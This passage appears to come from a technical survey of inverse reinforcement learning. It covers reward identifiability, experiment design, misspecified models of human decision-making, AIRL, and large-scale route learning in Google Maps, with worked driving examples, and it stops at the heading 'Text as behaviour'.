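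The result also depends on which actions the model lists. If the model gives each road two interchangeable actions instead of one, it also adds a bonus for randomness to the roads, and the same behaviour implies $w_A = -0.69$. So "identifiable" here assumes that the observer's model of the choices is correct.

There are usually more equations than unknowns, so the data can refute the assumption that the reward depends only on the state. When no state-only reward fits, Cao and colleagues suggest that the observer could use the least-squares solution for $v$, which keeps the reward's dependence on actions small.

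### A second environment or a different discount factor

If rewards may depend on actions, the observer needs other evidence. Suppose a less patient driver with $\gamma = 0.5$ has the same rewards as the driver who turns right two times out of three. A trip now includes only one discounted step on the road, so the log odds of a right turn are

$$r_{\text{right}} + r_R - r_{\text{left}} - r_L$$

Both drivers like the turn if the impatient driver also turns right 67 per cent of the time, and the road if the figure is 52 per cent. Subtracting one driver's log odds from the other's leaves $8(r_R - r_L)$, which gives the preference between the roads and then the preference between the turns. Adding a constant to the rewards for both turns, or for both roads, still doesn't change either driver's behaviour, so two of the four rewards remain free.

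Cao and colleagues give the general condition for identifying a reward from two causal-entropy experts who share it but face different discount factors or transition probabilities. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates the condition in terms of potentials. The two policies determine the reward up to a constant unless shaping with one non-constant potential in the first environment has exactly the same effect on the reward as shaping with another in the second. For $n$ states, this means that a system of linear equations in $2n$ unknowns must have rank $2n - 1$, the highest possible because constants always solve it.

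Even when this condition holds, an observer can learn little if the environments are too similar. In the example, an error of 0.1 in the difference between the two drivers' log odds becomes an error of about 0.01 in $r_R - r_L$. If the second driver's discount factor is 0.89 instead of 0.5, the same error becomes 0.11, which is larger than the 0.077 the observer is trying to measure.

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) considers both identification and transfer to new environments. The patient and impatient drivers show why these goals differ. Their choices leave two numbers undetermined, but every reward that fits both drivers gives the same prediction for the swapped roads, because that prediction depends only on $r_R - r_L$ and $r_{\text{right}} - r_{\text{left}}$. Whether the drivers would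 wait at the junction depends on the two undetermined numbers.

### Deadlines

Observing an expert who faces a deadline can replace observing the expert in a second environment. At the last decision, the expert compares only immediate rewards. At the decision before that, the expert also considers where each action leads, so the difference between the two choices reveals the value of the next states.

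*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) shows that if actions have deterministic outcomes and every path starts in the same state, the path frequencies of a causal-entropy expert always determine the difference in total reward between any two paths. To divide these totals among individual states and actions, the observer also needs sufficiently varied paths.

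Random outcomes can prevent even the first part. Kim and colleagues give the example of an environment where every action leads to every state with equal probability. One state may be worth 10 more than the others, but the agent can't influence how often it gets there, so its behaviour doesn't reveal the difference.

Cao and colleagues extend the analysis to random transitions, assuming that the reward stays the same over time and that the reward at the deadline is known. If the agent can be in any state at the last decision, the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the possible action sequences produce $n$ linearly independent lists of expected discounted visits to each state, where $n$ is the number of states. With two decisions at the original junction, which has three states, there are only two lists, $(1, 0.9, 0)$ and $(1, 0, 0.9)$. If the driver can wait, there is a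 third list, $(1.9, 0, 0)$, and two decisions are enough.

In some environments, behaviour cannot fully reveal the reward, however late the deadline is. If every move on a board goes from a white square to a black one or back, we can add $c$ to the reward of every white square and subtract $c/\gamma$ from that of every black square without changing any choice, because the two changes cancel over each pair of steps.

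### Experiments that the observer designs

The results so far take the environments as given. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the observer design them. They assume that the expert is optimal and that its rewards depend only on the state. They separate two causes of ambiguity. No experiment can determine the reward's units and zero point, because these are a matter of representation. The remaining ambiguity exists only because the experiments so far did not distinguish between the candidate rewards, and further experiments can remove it.

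An observer who can set any transition probabilities needs very few experiments. For $d$ states, the method has two stages:

1. Pair up the states and let the agent choose which state of each pair to stay in. The preferred states go on to the next round, as in a knockout tournament, until the best state remains. A similar tournament finds the worst.
2. In every other state, offer a choice between staying there forever and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best state otherwise. Adjust $\alpha$ by binary search until the agent is indifferent.

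If the worst state is worth 0 and the best 1, the agent is indifferent when the state is worth $1 - \alpha$. A driver with weights $(2, 0, 1)$ on A, L and R would be indifferent between R and an even gamble between A and L, which shows that R's weight is halfway between the other two. At the original junction, this driver always turned right, just like one who cared only about R.

Each experiment tests all the states at once, so the number of experiments grows only with $\log(d/\varepsilon)$, where $d$ is the number of states and $\varepsilon$ is the precision. For 1,000 states and a precision of 0.01, about 26 experiments are enough. But a constant reward fits any behaviour, so no number of experiments can rule it out.

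Amin and Singh consider such complete control over the environment unrealistic. They recommend that an observer with only a limited set of environments choose, at each step, the one guaranteed to eliminate the largest share of the remaining possible rewards. Suppose the weights on A, L and R lie between 0 and 1. Watching a driver always turn right at the original junction eliminates half of the possible combinations. If the driver could also have waited forever but still turned right, only a third remain.

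The more the observer already knows, the less uncertainty about the reward each new experiment removes. Amin and Singh use this property to prove that the greedy method does nearly as well as the best possible plan of $n$ experiments, though it may need a logarithmic factor more experiments.

Amin and Singh tested the idea on 10×10 mazes where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. For comparison, they applied Ng and Russell's linear program to single mazes, using 100 random mazes and ten penalties. Even the best combination of maze and penalty, chosen with hindsight, had an average error of more than 5 on its worst-estimated square. They report that choosing several mazes to shrink the set of possible rewards was effective.

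### Learning a person's values over many tasks

An assistant that works for someone every day sees that person in many environments but can seldom choose them. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) divide the person's reward in each task into a known part specific to the task, such as parking a car in a tight space, and an unknown part that is the same in every task, such as courtesy towards other drivers.

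The known part also supplies a unit of measurement. If the driver gives up a parking space worth 1 to avoid blocking a neighbour, courtesy is worth at least 1 in the same units. The learner may therefore be able to identify the unknown part up to an additive constant, whereas Amin and Singh's 2016 method left the units undetermined as well.

If the learner can set the task rewards, it lets the person choose in each state between staying and moving to a fixed reference state, and varies the task reward for staying. As in the 2016 method, it runs a binary search in every state at once. If the unknown rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations are enough for a precision of 0.01, however many states there are.

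When the learner cannot choose the tasks, it may never identify the reward, because the same task could come up every day, but it can still limit its mistakes. The learner keeps an ellipsoid containing all the rewards it still considers possible and acts optimally for the reward at the centre. The person intervenes only if the policy falls short by more than $\varepsilon$, and then demonstrates the right behaviour. Each demonstration rules out half of the ellipsoid, and the learner fits a smaller ellipsoid around the remaining half.

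With $d$ unknown numbers, the total number of mistakes is at most

$$2d(d+1) \ln \frac{4\sqrt{d}}{\varepsilon}$$

For three states, one of which serves as the zero point, and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ per step, this gives 48 mistakes over an unlimited number of tasks. In the worst case, any algorithm's mistakes grow at least in proportion to $d$. If the same task keeps coming up, the learner makes at most one mistake, then copies the demonstration and learns almost nothing more about the person's values.

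### Finite data and the whole set of rewards

With limited data, the observer has to estimate the policy before applying any of these formulas. The reward contains the logarithm of each action's probability, so it is hardest to estimate when some actions are rare. Estimating the log odds of a right turn with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 450 trips by the driver who turns right two times out of three, and about 10,000 by a driver who turns right 99 per cent of the time.

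*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies how errors in the estimated policy affect the estimated reward. It uses least squares to select one reward from the set that fits the expert's behaviour, and proves finite-sample bounds on the error in estimating that reward. It also proves minimax guarantees, which concern the best accuracy any method could achieve in the worst case. More data make the estimate of the selected reward more precise, but do not show that the expert has this reward rather than another in the set.

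An observer can work with the whole set of reward functions that fit the behaviour instead of selecting one. For a causal-entropy expert, Cao and colleagues' formula describes this set completely. For an optimal expert, Ng and Russell's inequalities define it, and each further experiment adds more inequalities. In both cases, linear programs can find the largest and smallest values that any weighted sum of the individual rewards takes across the set.

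Some questions have the same answer under every reward that fits the behaviour. For example, a toll of 0.05 for each step on R lowers the log odds of a right turn by 0.45, so the driver's share of right turns would fall from 67 to 56 per cent. The answers to other questions vary widely. If the rewards depend only on the state and lie between −1 and 1, waiting at the junction forever could be worth anything from 18 less than turning right to about 17 more.

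## When the assumed decision rule is unknown or wrong

Every method so far assumes a rule by which the expert turns rewards into actions, and the results on identifiability assume that the observer knows this rule. Nobody knows the rule that a real driver follows. Here are five accounts of the driver in the two-road example who turns right two times out of three:

| How the driver chooses | Implied $w_R - w_L$ |
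|---|---|
| Prefers R, but chooses noisily by the causal-entropy rule | 0.077 |
| Has no preference, and breaks the tie by habit | 0 |
| Chooses noisily, but wrongly believes that turning right leads to L and turning left leads to R | −0.077 |
| Has an errand on R on two trips in three and on L on the others | Positive on two thirds of trips, negative on the rest |
| Always prefers R, but finds it closed on a third of trips | Positive, of any size |

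The mistaken driver wants to be on L but gets there on only one trip in three. No single reward is correct for the driver with errands.

A car that takes over the driving has to pick one of these accounts. Suppose the road the driver wants is worth 1 per step and the other road is worth 0. A car that always turns right raises the average value of a trip from 6 to 9 if the driver always wants R and turns left by mistake, but lowers it from 9 to 6 if the driver has errands on both roads.

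### Planners and rewards

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a pair $(p, r)$, where $p$ is a planner and $r$ is a reward function. The planner maps any reward function to a policy, so it contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the policy $\pi = p(r)$ and wants to recover $r$.

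Without assumptions about $p$, the behaviour says nothing about $r$. For any policy and any reward, some planner connects the two, because one possible planner returns that policy whatever the reward is. For the driver who always turns right, these pairs all fit:

- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and a reward of 1 for whatever this driver does and 0 for anything else
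- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and a reward of −1 for whatever this driver does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that ignores the reward and always returns this driver's policy, and a reward of zero

If a planner $p$ and a reward $r$ fit the observed behaviour, so do $-p$ and $-r$, where $-p$ is the planner that treats each reward as $p$ would treat its negative. Both pairs produce exactly the same behaviour. For example, a skilled driver who wants to arrive safely and a perfectly inept one who wants to crash would drive the same way.

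Observing the driver in more environments doesn't solve this problem. Amin and Singh could use experiments to narrow down the reward because they assumed an optimal expert. The inept driver behaves the same as the skilled driver in every environment, so no experiment that only observes behaviour can tell them apart.

Armstrong and Mindermann also apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show how much reward a machine can lose through this ignorance. Whatever policy the machine follows, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half of the largest possible shortfall. If the weights at the junction lie between −1 and 1, a car that always picks the same road can lose 18, the largest possible shortfall, and one that tosses a coin can still lose 9 on average.

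### Why preferring simple explanations is not enough

Many theories fit any set of data, and scientists usually prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether the same preference would pick out the right planner and reward. They measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object.

Suppose the shortest program that reproduces everything a person would do is a million bits long, and a basic operation, such as applying a planner to a reward, takes at most 100 bits. Adding that operation to a program for any fitting pair gives a program for the behaviour, so no fitting pair can be shorter than 999,900 bits. A few basic operations also turn the program for the behaviour into any of the three pairs in the list, so those pairs are within a few hundred bits of the minimum. The true pair can be at most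 a few hundred bits shorter than they are, even if the person's brain contains a tidy planner and a tidy reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann suspect that the true pair is much longer, because it has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the planner would have to include such details. People also disagree about what counts as rational, across cultures and even with their own earlier opinions. A particular division into bias and preference would therefore contain information that is not in the behaviour. This part of the argument is a conjecture that they defend with examples instead of a proof.

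The proved part also has a gap, because program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the true pair is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring the basic operations to be short, but this still allows program lengths to differ by some number of bits. If each extra bit halves a pair's prior probability, a difference of 20 bits changes the odds by a factor of about a million. A simplicity prior could therefore still strongly favour a reward over its negative. But there is no reason to expect it to favour the right one, since a program that looks for the smallest value need not be longer than one that looks for the largest.

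Counting running time as well as length doesn't help, because the pair with the indifferent planner runs about as fast as the behaviour itself. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three pairs above, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect similar tricks to produce others.

### Evidence from outside the behaviour

People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. The two call these normative assumptions, and think a few simple ones might be enough for a machine to infer the rest from data.

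The process that produces the behaviour could provide extra evidence. In their example, Alice has a strong poker hand and Bob is betting confidently. She might call because she wants his money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or because she wants to flatter him by losing and has inferred from his confidence that his hand is better. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But we would need to know what the program's variables stand for, and the equivalent problem for a human brain is much harder.

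Another option is to base the planner on psychology. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list earlier work that replaced the usual assumptions with hyperbolic discounting, in which people discount the near future most steeply, or with sensitivity to risk. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated several such biases by changing one part of the Bellman equation at a time. For example, an optimistic planner inflates the probability of good outcomes, and a short-sighted one uses a lower discount factor.

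Chan and colleagues found that treating a biased person as noisily rational can be worse than learning nothing from the demonstrations. They scored an observer by the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the true reward. One set of tests used random MDPs with 64 candidate rewards. If all 64 are equally likely in advance, an observer who ignores the demonstrations scores $\ln 64$, or about 4.2, and one who is misled into giving the true reward a probability of 1 per cent scores 4.6, which is worse. Assuming the right type of bias helped even when the assumed strength was wrong.

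Chan and colleagues also found that a bias can make behaviour more informative if the observer models it correctly. In their driving example, a rational driver merges the same way whether or not they like speed, but a short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake on the right, which reveals the preference. These results come from simulations, because they had no independent way of knowing a real person's reward.

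Assuming the wrong bias can do harm too. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who allows a month for a two-week paper, works late into the night and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but an observer who assumes hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing at night.

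### Learning the planner from data

Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner along with the reward. They used a neural network that takes a map and a reward and returns a policy. Gradient descent can adjust the network to fit known rewards, or adjust the rewards to fit a given network.

To get around Armstrong and Mindermann's result, Shah et al. (2019) assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. They also tried two ways to rule out the mirror-image explanation, in which the person has the opposite rewards and plans to minimize them. One algorithm first learns the planner from tasks where the reward is known. The other assumes that the person is close to optimal, so it trains a neural network model of the person's planner to imitate an optimal one, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together.

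They tested both on 14×14 grids with simulated demonstrators. Six demonstrators were optimal, short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or one of two kinds of hyperbolic discounter, and six more were noisy versions of these. Each algorithm received 8,000 of the demonstrator's policies, and the first one also received the rewards for 7,000 of them. The table shows how much true reward an optimal planner earns with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum, averaged from the paper's results for each demonstrator:

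| Model of the demonstrator | Without noise | With noise | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed optimal, neural planner | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Assumed Boltzmann-rational, neural planner | 75 | 85 | 80 |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Learned, starting from optimal | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Assumed near-optimal, exact planner | 96 | 48 | 72 |

Learning the planner was better on average than assuming one. Shah and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the loss from using an approximate neural planner outweighs the benefit of learning the planner. This is true for the demonstrators without noise, where the exact planner's wrong assumptions about bias did little harm, but not for the noisy ones, where the exact planner did very badly.

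The assumption of near-optimality was essential. Without initial training on optimal behaviour, the second algorithm earned about 3 per cent of the maximum reward. Learning the planner also required thousands of examples of the same bias in similar tasks, and few real people will provide that many.

### Which mistakes are harmless

If every model of people is somewhat wrong, an observer needs to know which errors are harmless. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied this question for the standard decision rules, assuming unlimited data. They proved in their main lemma that an error is harmless exactly when the person behaves as though they had swapped their reward for an equivalent one and then followed the assumed rule. For example, if a Boltzmann-rational driver's reliability $\beta$ is half what the observer assumed, the driver behaves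 as though the reward had been halved, which changes only its units.

"Equivalent" can mean that two rewards have the same optimal policies, or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order:

| Assumed rule | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None, and the ranking may be wrong even without an error |
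| Boltzmann-rational | Any rule that gives every action some probability and the best actions the most | A wrong $\beta$ only |
| Causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on randomness only |

The Boltzmann assumption is the most robust. An observer who makes it will correctly conclude that R is better as long as the driver turns towards the better road more often than not, for whatever reason. The mistaken driver in the first table doesn't meet this condition, and a causal-entropy driver may not either. For example, the causal-entropy driver who can wait for one step and then choose again usually waits under weights of $(0, 0, 0.077)$, although turning right at once is worth more, so the observer would wrongly conclude that waiting is best.

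None of the standard rules tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate found the first of these surprising, since researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. The two-road example shows how a small error can grow. Suppose the driver's discount factor is 0.89 and the observer assumes 0.9. To the observer, adding $0.9K$ to the reward for turning right and subtracting $0.1K$ from each step on R is harmless potential shaping. At 0.89 there are only about 8.09 discounted steps on R instead of 9, so what remains is

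$$0.9K - 0.1K \times 8.09 \approx 0.09K$$

The data place no limit on $K$, so the algorithm could return a reward with $K = -100$. If a planner then uses that reward with the driver's real discount factor, turning right loses about 9 in value and the planner turns left.

This can't happen if the reward depends only on the road. The observer then infers a difference of 0.077 between the roads instead of the correct 0.086, but still knows which one the driver prefers. Skalse and Abate note that their negative results may not hold when the observer knows the reward belongs to a restricted class. They also expected that a nearly correct discount factor would lead to similar policies, but left this for later work.

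Skalse and Abate returned to misspecification in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), which measures how far apart two rewards are, not only whether they are equivalent. Shaping a reward, redistributing it or changing its units does not affect the distance, which is 0 for rewards that rank all policies in the same order and 1 for a non-trivial reward and its negative. They concluded that very mild errors in the assumed decision rule can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

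### Experiments with wrong models of people

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more optimistic conclusion, though they also started with a negative result. When actions are continuous, they can construct, for any dataset, a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the observer assumes but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. This person's behaviour differs from the assumed behaviour only in tiny intervals around the recorded actions, and they think such a person is unlikely to exist.

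Their positive result concerns reward parameters $\theta$ that the observer estimates by maximum likelihood. If $\pi^*$ is the person's real policy and $\tilde\pi$ the assumed one, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_s\Big[ D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big) \Big]$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the relative entropy between the two sets of action probabilities at the true parameters. A better model of the person therefore gives a tighter limit on the error in the reward. The constant $c$ comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity, which requires the log-probability of every action to curve downwards at a minimum rate as the parameters change in any direction.

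The theorem depends heavily on that assumption. At the two-road junction, the log-probability of a turn does not change with $w_A$, so the theorem does not apply to the three weights together. It can apply if $w_R - w_L$ is the only unknown and has a limited range. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward, which real problems rarely have. They also object to measuring error by the distance between parameters, because two rewards can be close by that measure and still rank policies in opposite orders. The two sets of results are compatible, because small errors in the assumed decision rule can be disastrous when the reward could be almost anything, but are much less dangerous when the observer knows everything about the reward except a few numbers.

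Hong and colleagues' experiments are all of the second type, and each has one unknown number. In three 8×4 grids, a simulated person could walk to a goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer square worth 1. Moves went astray 30 per cent of the time, and some squares contained lava. The observer knew everything except the value of the goal, and assumed that the person was noisily rational and had correct beliefs. In fact, the simulated people either underestimated the chance of going astray or cared too little about the future. As this bias increased, the real policy diverged further from the assumed one, and the error in the inferred value grew less than proportionally to that divergence.

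The other tests used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and the unknown number was the pad's horizontal position. Simulated players who misjudged the engine's power, or were still learning the game, gave similar results. Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing a simplified version. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways, so an observer who assumed they were near-optimal would infer the wrong position for the pad.

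The researchers trained a single policy to imitate all ten players and treated it as the true human policy. For the observer's model, they mixed this policy with a near-optimal one in varying proportions. The error in the pad's position shrank as the share of the human policy in the model grew. They saw no sign that a small modelling error led to a large error in the reward.

This is encouraging, but the test was easy. The observer's model improved by including more and more of the policy that generated the data, so it was bound to be right eventually. A psychologist's model of the players would have errors that don't shrink in this way, and the pad's position is much easier to infer than a person's values.

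## Reusable rewards, road routing and language models (2017–2026)

Guided cost learning produced cost functions that worked poorly when the cup moved, and GAIL produced no reusable cost function. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) introduced AIRL, which kept GAIL's adversarial training but redesigned the discriminator to produce a reward that would still work after the environment changed.

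### A discriminator that contains the reward

Finn and colleagues had shown in 2016 that a discriminator of a special form contains a reward, but theirs judged whole paths. When Fu and colleagues implemented it, it overfitted and failed on all but the simplest of four benchmark tasks. AIRL judges single steps instead. If $D$ is again the probability that a step came from the learner,

$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s) + e^{f(s,a,s')}}$$

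Here $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the learner's probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$, which it can calculate, and $f$ is a learned function. The learner's reward is $\ln(1-D) - \ln D$, which simplifies to $f - \ln \pi(a \mid s)$. Once the learner matches the expert, $D$ is 0.5 at every step, so $e^f$ equals the expert's probability of taking that action.

If $f$ can be any function of the state and action, training therefore ends with $f = \ln \pi_E(a \mid s)$, the reward that only restates the expert's policy. Fu and colleagues avoid this by splitting $f$ into two learned functions of the state:

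$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

The last two terms have the form of potential shaping. The designer keeps $g$ as the reward and discards $h$. Fu and colleagues prove that $g$ equals the true reward up to a constant if actions have deterministic outcomes, the true reward depends only on the state, and the transitions meet a further condition.

For the driver in the two-road example who turns right two times out of three, $f$ must be $\ln \tfrac23$ for a right turn and $\ln \tfrac13$ for a left turn. It is 0 on the roads, where the driver has nothing to decide. This gives

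$$g(A) + 0.9h(R) - h(A) = \ln \tfrac23, \qquad g(A) + 0.9h(L) - h(A) = \ln \tfrac13$$

$$g(R) = 0.1h(R), \qquad g(L) = 0.1h(L)$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $h(R) - h(L) = 0.77$, so $g(R) - g(L) = 0.077$, as in the maximum-entropy model. The junction's own reward $g(A)$ can still take any value, because $h(A)$ cancels it.

If roadworks swap the two roads, as in the earlier example, $g$ predicts correctly for a driver who likes being on R but incorrectly for one who likes turning right.

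### Moved walls and disabled legs

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on random MDPs with 16 states and 4 actions, where only one state had a reward. The version with a state-only reward recovered the true reward up to a constant, and its policy was still optimal when the transition probabilities changed. When the reward could also depend on the action, the policy did only slightly better than random in the new environment.

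They then tried two harder changes. In the first, they moved a wall in a maze so that the route to the goal ran round the right side instead of the left. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently, while the other methods had learned to follow the old, blocked path. In the second, a simulated four-legged robot learned to run, and the researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs. A new policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward learned to turn and crawl with the hind legs, and scored 130. The policy copied from GAIL scored −59, and the path-based method scored about −44. Training on the true reward gave 316, more than twice AIRL's score.

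The state-only restriction can lower performance when the environment stays the same. On the HalfCheetah running task, AIRL scored 892 with a state-only reward and 1,840 with a reward that also depended on the action.

Two details of the training may also have helped with transfer. In the robot and maze experiments, $g$ was a linear function and only the shaping term $h$ was a neural network. The discriminator also trained on samples from the previous 20 policies, because a reward fitted only to the latest policy tends to stop penalizing the mistakes of earlier ones, and a new policy trained from scratch can then repeat them.

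### Which environments reveal the reward

Fu and colleagues' condition on the transitions is the early version of Cao and colleagues' test. It links two states if both can follow the same state, and requires these links to connect all the states. It doesn't depend on which action leads where. If a single action leads at random to L or R, the condition links L and R, but the driver never chooses between them, so an observer can't tell from the driver's behaviour which is better.

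In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) proposed a different condition, that $P - I$ must have rank $n - 1$, where $P$ is the transition matrix under the expert's policy and $n$ is the number of states. In their counterexample to the original condition, one state leads to itself and to two states the agent can never leave, with probability 1/3 each. The links connect all three states, but $P - I$ has rank 1 instead of the required 2.

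This counterexample looks like the two-road junction with an option to wait. The objection is correct if one action produces the three outcomes at random. It fails if the driver chooses among three separate actions, because the choices then reveal all three weights up to a constant. The matrix $P$ can be the same in both cases because it averages over the expert's actions.

The rank condition can also hold when behaviour reveals nothing about the reward. On a one-way ring road where the driver can only continue to the next segment, $P - I$ has rank $n - 1$, yet every reward produces the same behaviour. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that the rank condition holds naturally in environments with very many states, but this gives little assurance that the reward can be recovered if the condition is not sufficient.

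Zhang and colleagues also warn against learning the reward with soft actor-critic, a popular algorithm that gives the learner a bonus for acting randomly. They show that the bonus makes the learned reward partly encode the expert's policy, so the reward transfers badly. Their proof assumes that the expert receives no such bonus. Including the bonus is correct for the causal-entropy expert that Fu and colleagues assume.

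All these conditions assume that the observer knows the expert's policy exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that Rolland and colleagues' rank condition for two experts no longer guarantees transfer when the observer has only demonstrations. It proves that two experts suffice for transfer to any environment if their transition probabilities differ enough, and that under certain conditions one expert suffices for small changes to the environment.

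### Starting where the expert has been

AIRL and GAIL don't solve a complete planning problem after each change to the reward, but their learners still have to discover good behaviour by trial and error. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) proves that the number of practice steps a traditional IRL learner needs can grow exponentially with the length of the task. Suppose a task needs ten correct choices in a row, each from four actions, and any mistake forfeits the reward. There are about a million possible sequences, and a learner that always starts from the beginning may have to try most of them.

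The learner can search less because the demonstrations show which states lie on a good path. If it starts in the expert's last state, it needs at most four attempts to find the right final action. It can then start one step earlier and use what it has just learned, so the whole task takes at most about 40 attempts. Swamy and colleagues' first algorithm works backwards in this way. Their second starts at random points in the demonstrations and trains a single policy for all of them. For both algorithms, the number of interactions needed grows only polynomially with the length of the task.

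To match the expert on the true reward, the learner only has to do about as well as the expert on each candidate reward, rather than find the best policy for each one. Policies that perform this well visit the states where the learner practises.

The disadvantage is that errors can compound as they do in cloning, with a loss that grows with the square of the task's length. The learner has practised in the expert's states, and an early mistake may take it elsewhere. It still has an advantage over cloning because it follows its own later policy to the end of each practice run. Suppose a driver may use the top two of three lanes, and the expert always stays in the middle. If the learner tends to drift down at the second step, a cloned policy still goes straight at the first step and may end up in the forbidden lane. With Swamy and colleagues' backwards method, the learner moves up first, which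 is safer.

Their practical algorithm, FILTER, starts some practice runs in the expert's states and the rest at the usual starting point. They compared it with a much-improved version of GAIL on five simulated robot and maze tasks, and FILTER found good policies significantly faster on four. An even split between the two kinds of start worked best for walking robots, while starting only from the expert's states worked best in mazes, where exploration is harder. The method needs a simulator that can start in any state, which a physical robot usually can't do.

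### Two hundred million road segments

Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, used 110 million recorded trips to learn rewards for a worldwide road network with about 200 million states, one per road segment. They learned a reward instead of a policy because one set of rewards serves all destinations, whereas a policy needs a separate instruction on each segment for every possible destination. Google can compute the rewards once and use a fast graph search to find the best route for each request.

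Their algorithm, receding horizon inverse planning (RHIP), treats three older methods as settings of one model. It assumes that a driver weighs up all continuations for the next $H$ decisions, as in the maximum-entropy model, and after that considers only the best path:

- $H = 0$ gives maximum margin planning, apart from the margin itself.
- $H = 1$ gives the action-based likelihood of Bayesian IRL.
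- Unlimited $H$ gives maximum-entropy IRL.

The commuter has three equally good routes to work, two of which share a road to a fork. At $H = 0$, the model picks one best route. At $H = 1$, it sends half of drivers toward the fork, because it counts only the best route beyond it. At $H = 2$, it counts both branches, so two thirds head for the fork.

In the experiments, $H = 10$ gave the most accurate routes and trained 70 per cent faster than the maximum-entropy model. A finite horizon also avoids sums over endless paths, which caused sudden jumps in the maximum-entropy model's training error when the penalties for using roads became too small.

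The researchers also made the road graph smaller. The software stores the exits of all segments in a rectangular table, so a few segments with many exits create empty cells for most of the others. The researchers split those segments into several with fewer exits each. They merged each segment with only one exit into the next, because the driver has no choice there. In a test area, these changes reduced the graph from 124,402 nodes to 84,944 and the width of the table from 4.9 exits to 3.0. Training ran 2.7 times as fast, with almost no change in accuracy. Merging is exact for a linear reward and approximate for a neural network.

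The table shows the percentage of trips in nine test cities for which the predicted route exactly matched the actual one. The flexible reward combines a neural network with a separate number for every road segment.

| Method | Driving, linear reward | Driving, flexible reward | Two-wheelers, flexible reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin planning | 42.4 | 46.8 | 52.2 |
| Bayesian, action-based | 45.2 | 49.9 | 55.5 |
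| Maximum entropy | 45.2 | 50.1 | 54.9 |
| RHIP | 45.5 | 50.3 | 55.6 |

For comparison, the fastest route matched 40.3 per cent of driving trips, and a version with hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns matched 42.7 per cent. Barnes and colleagues report relative improvements over the hand-tuned version of 15.9 per cent for driving and 24.1 per cent for two-wheelers. The share of matching driving routes rose from 42.8 to 49.6 per cent worldwide, while the two-wheeler figure comes only from the test cities.

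The form of the reward mattered more than the choice of probabilistic method. A flexible reward added about five points for each method, while RHIP led the next-best method by only 0.2 or 0.3 points. In the Pittsburgh taxi study, replacing action probabilities with path probabilities had added about one point, but in this study the two approaches performed almost equally well.

A separate number for every segment also makes the reward harder to interpret. In Nottingham, the map treated a road as private because of a gate that never closes. The algorithm raised the reward of the gated segment until the planner used it. This corrects the route, but the higher reward compensates for a map error and doesn't measure what travellers like. The researchers trained a separate model for each region, and these models were less accurate in other regions, so even road rewards transfer imperfectly.

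### Text as behaviour

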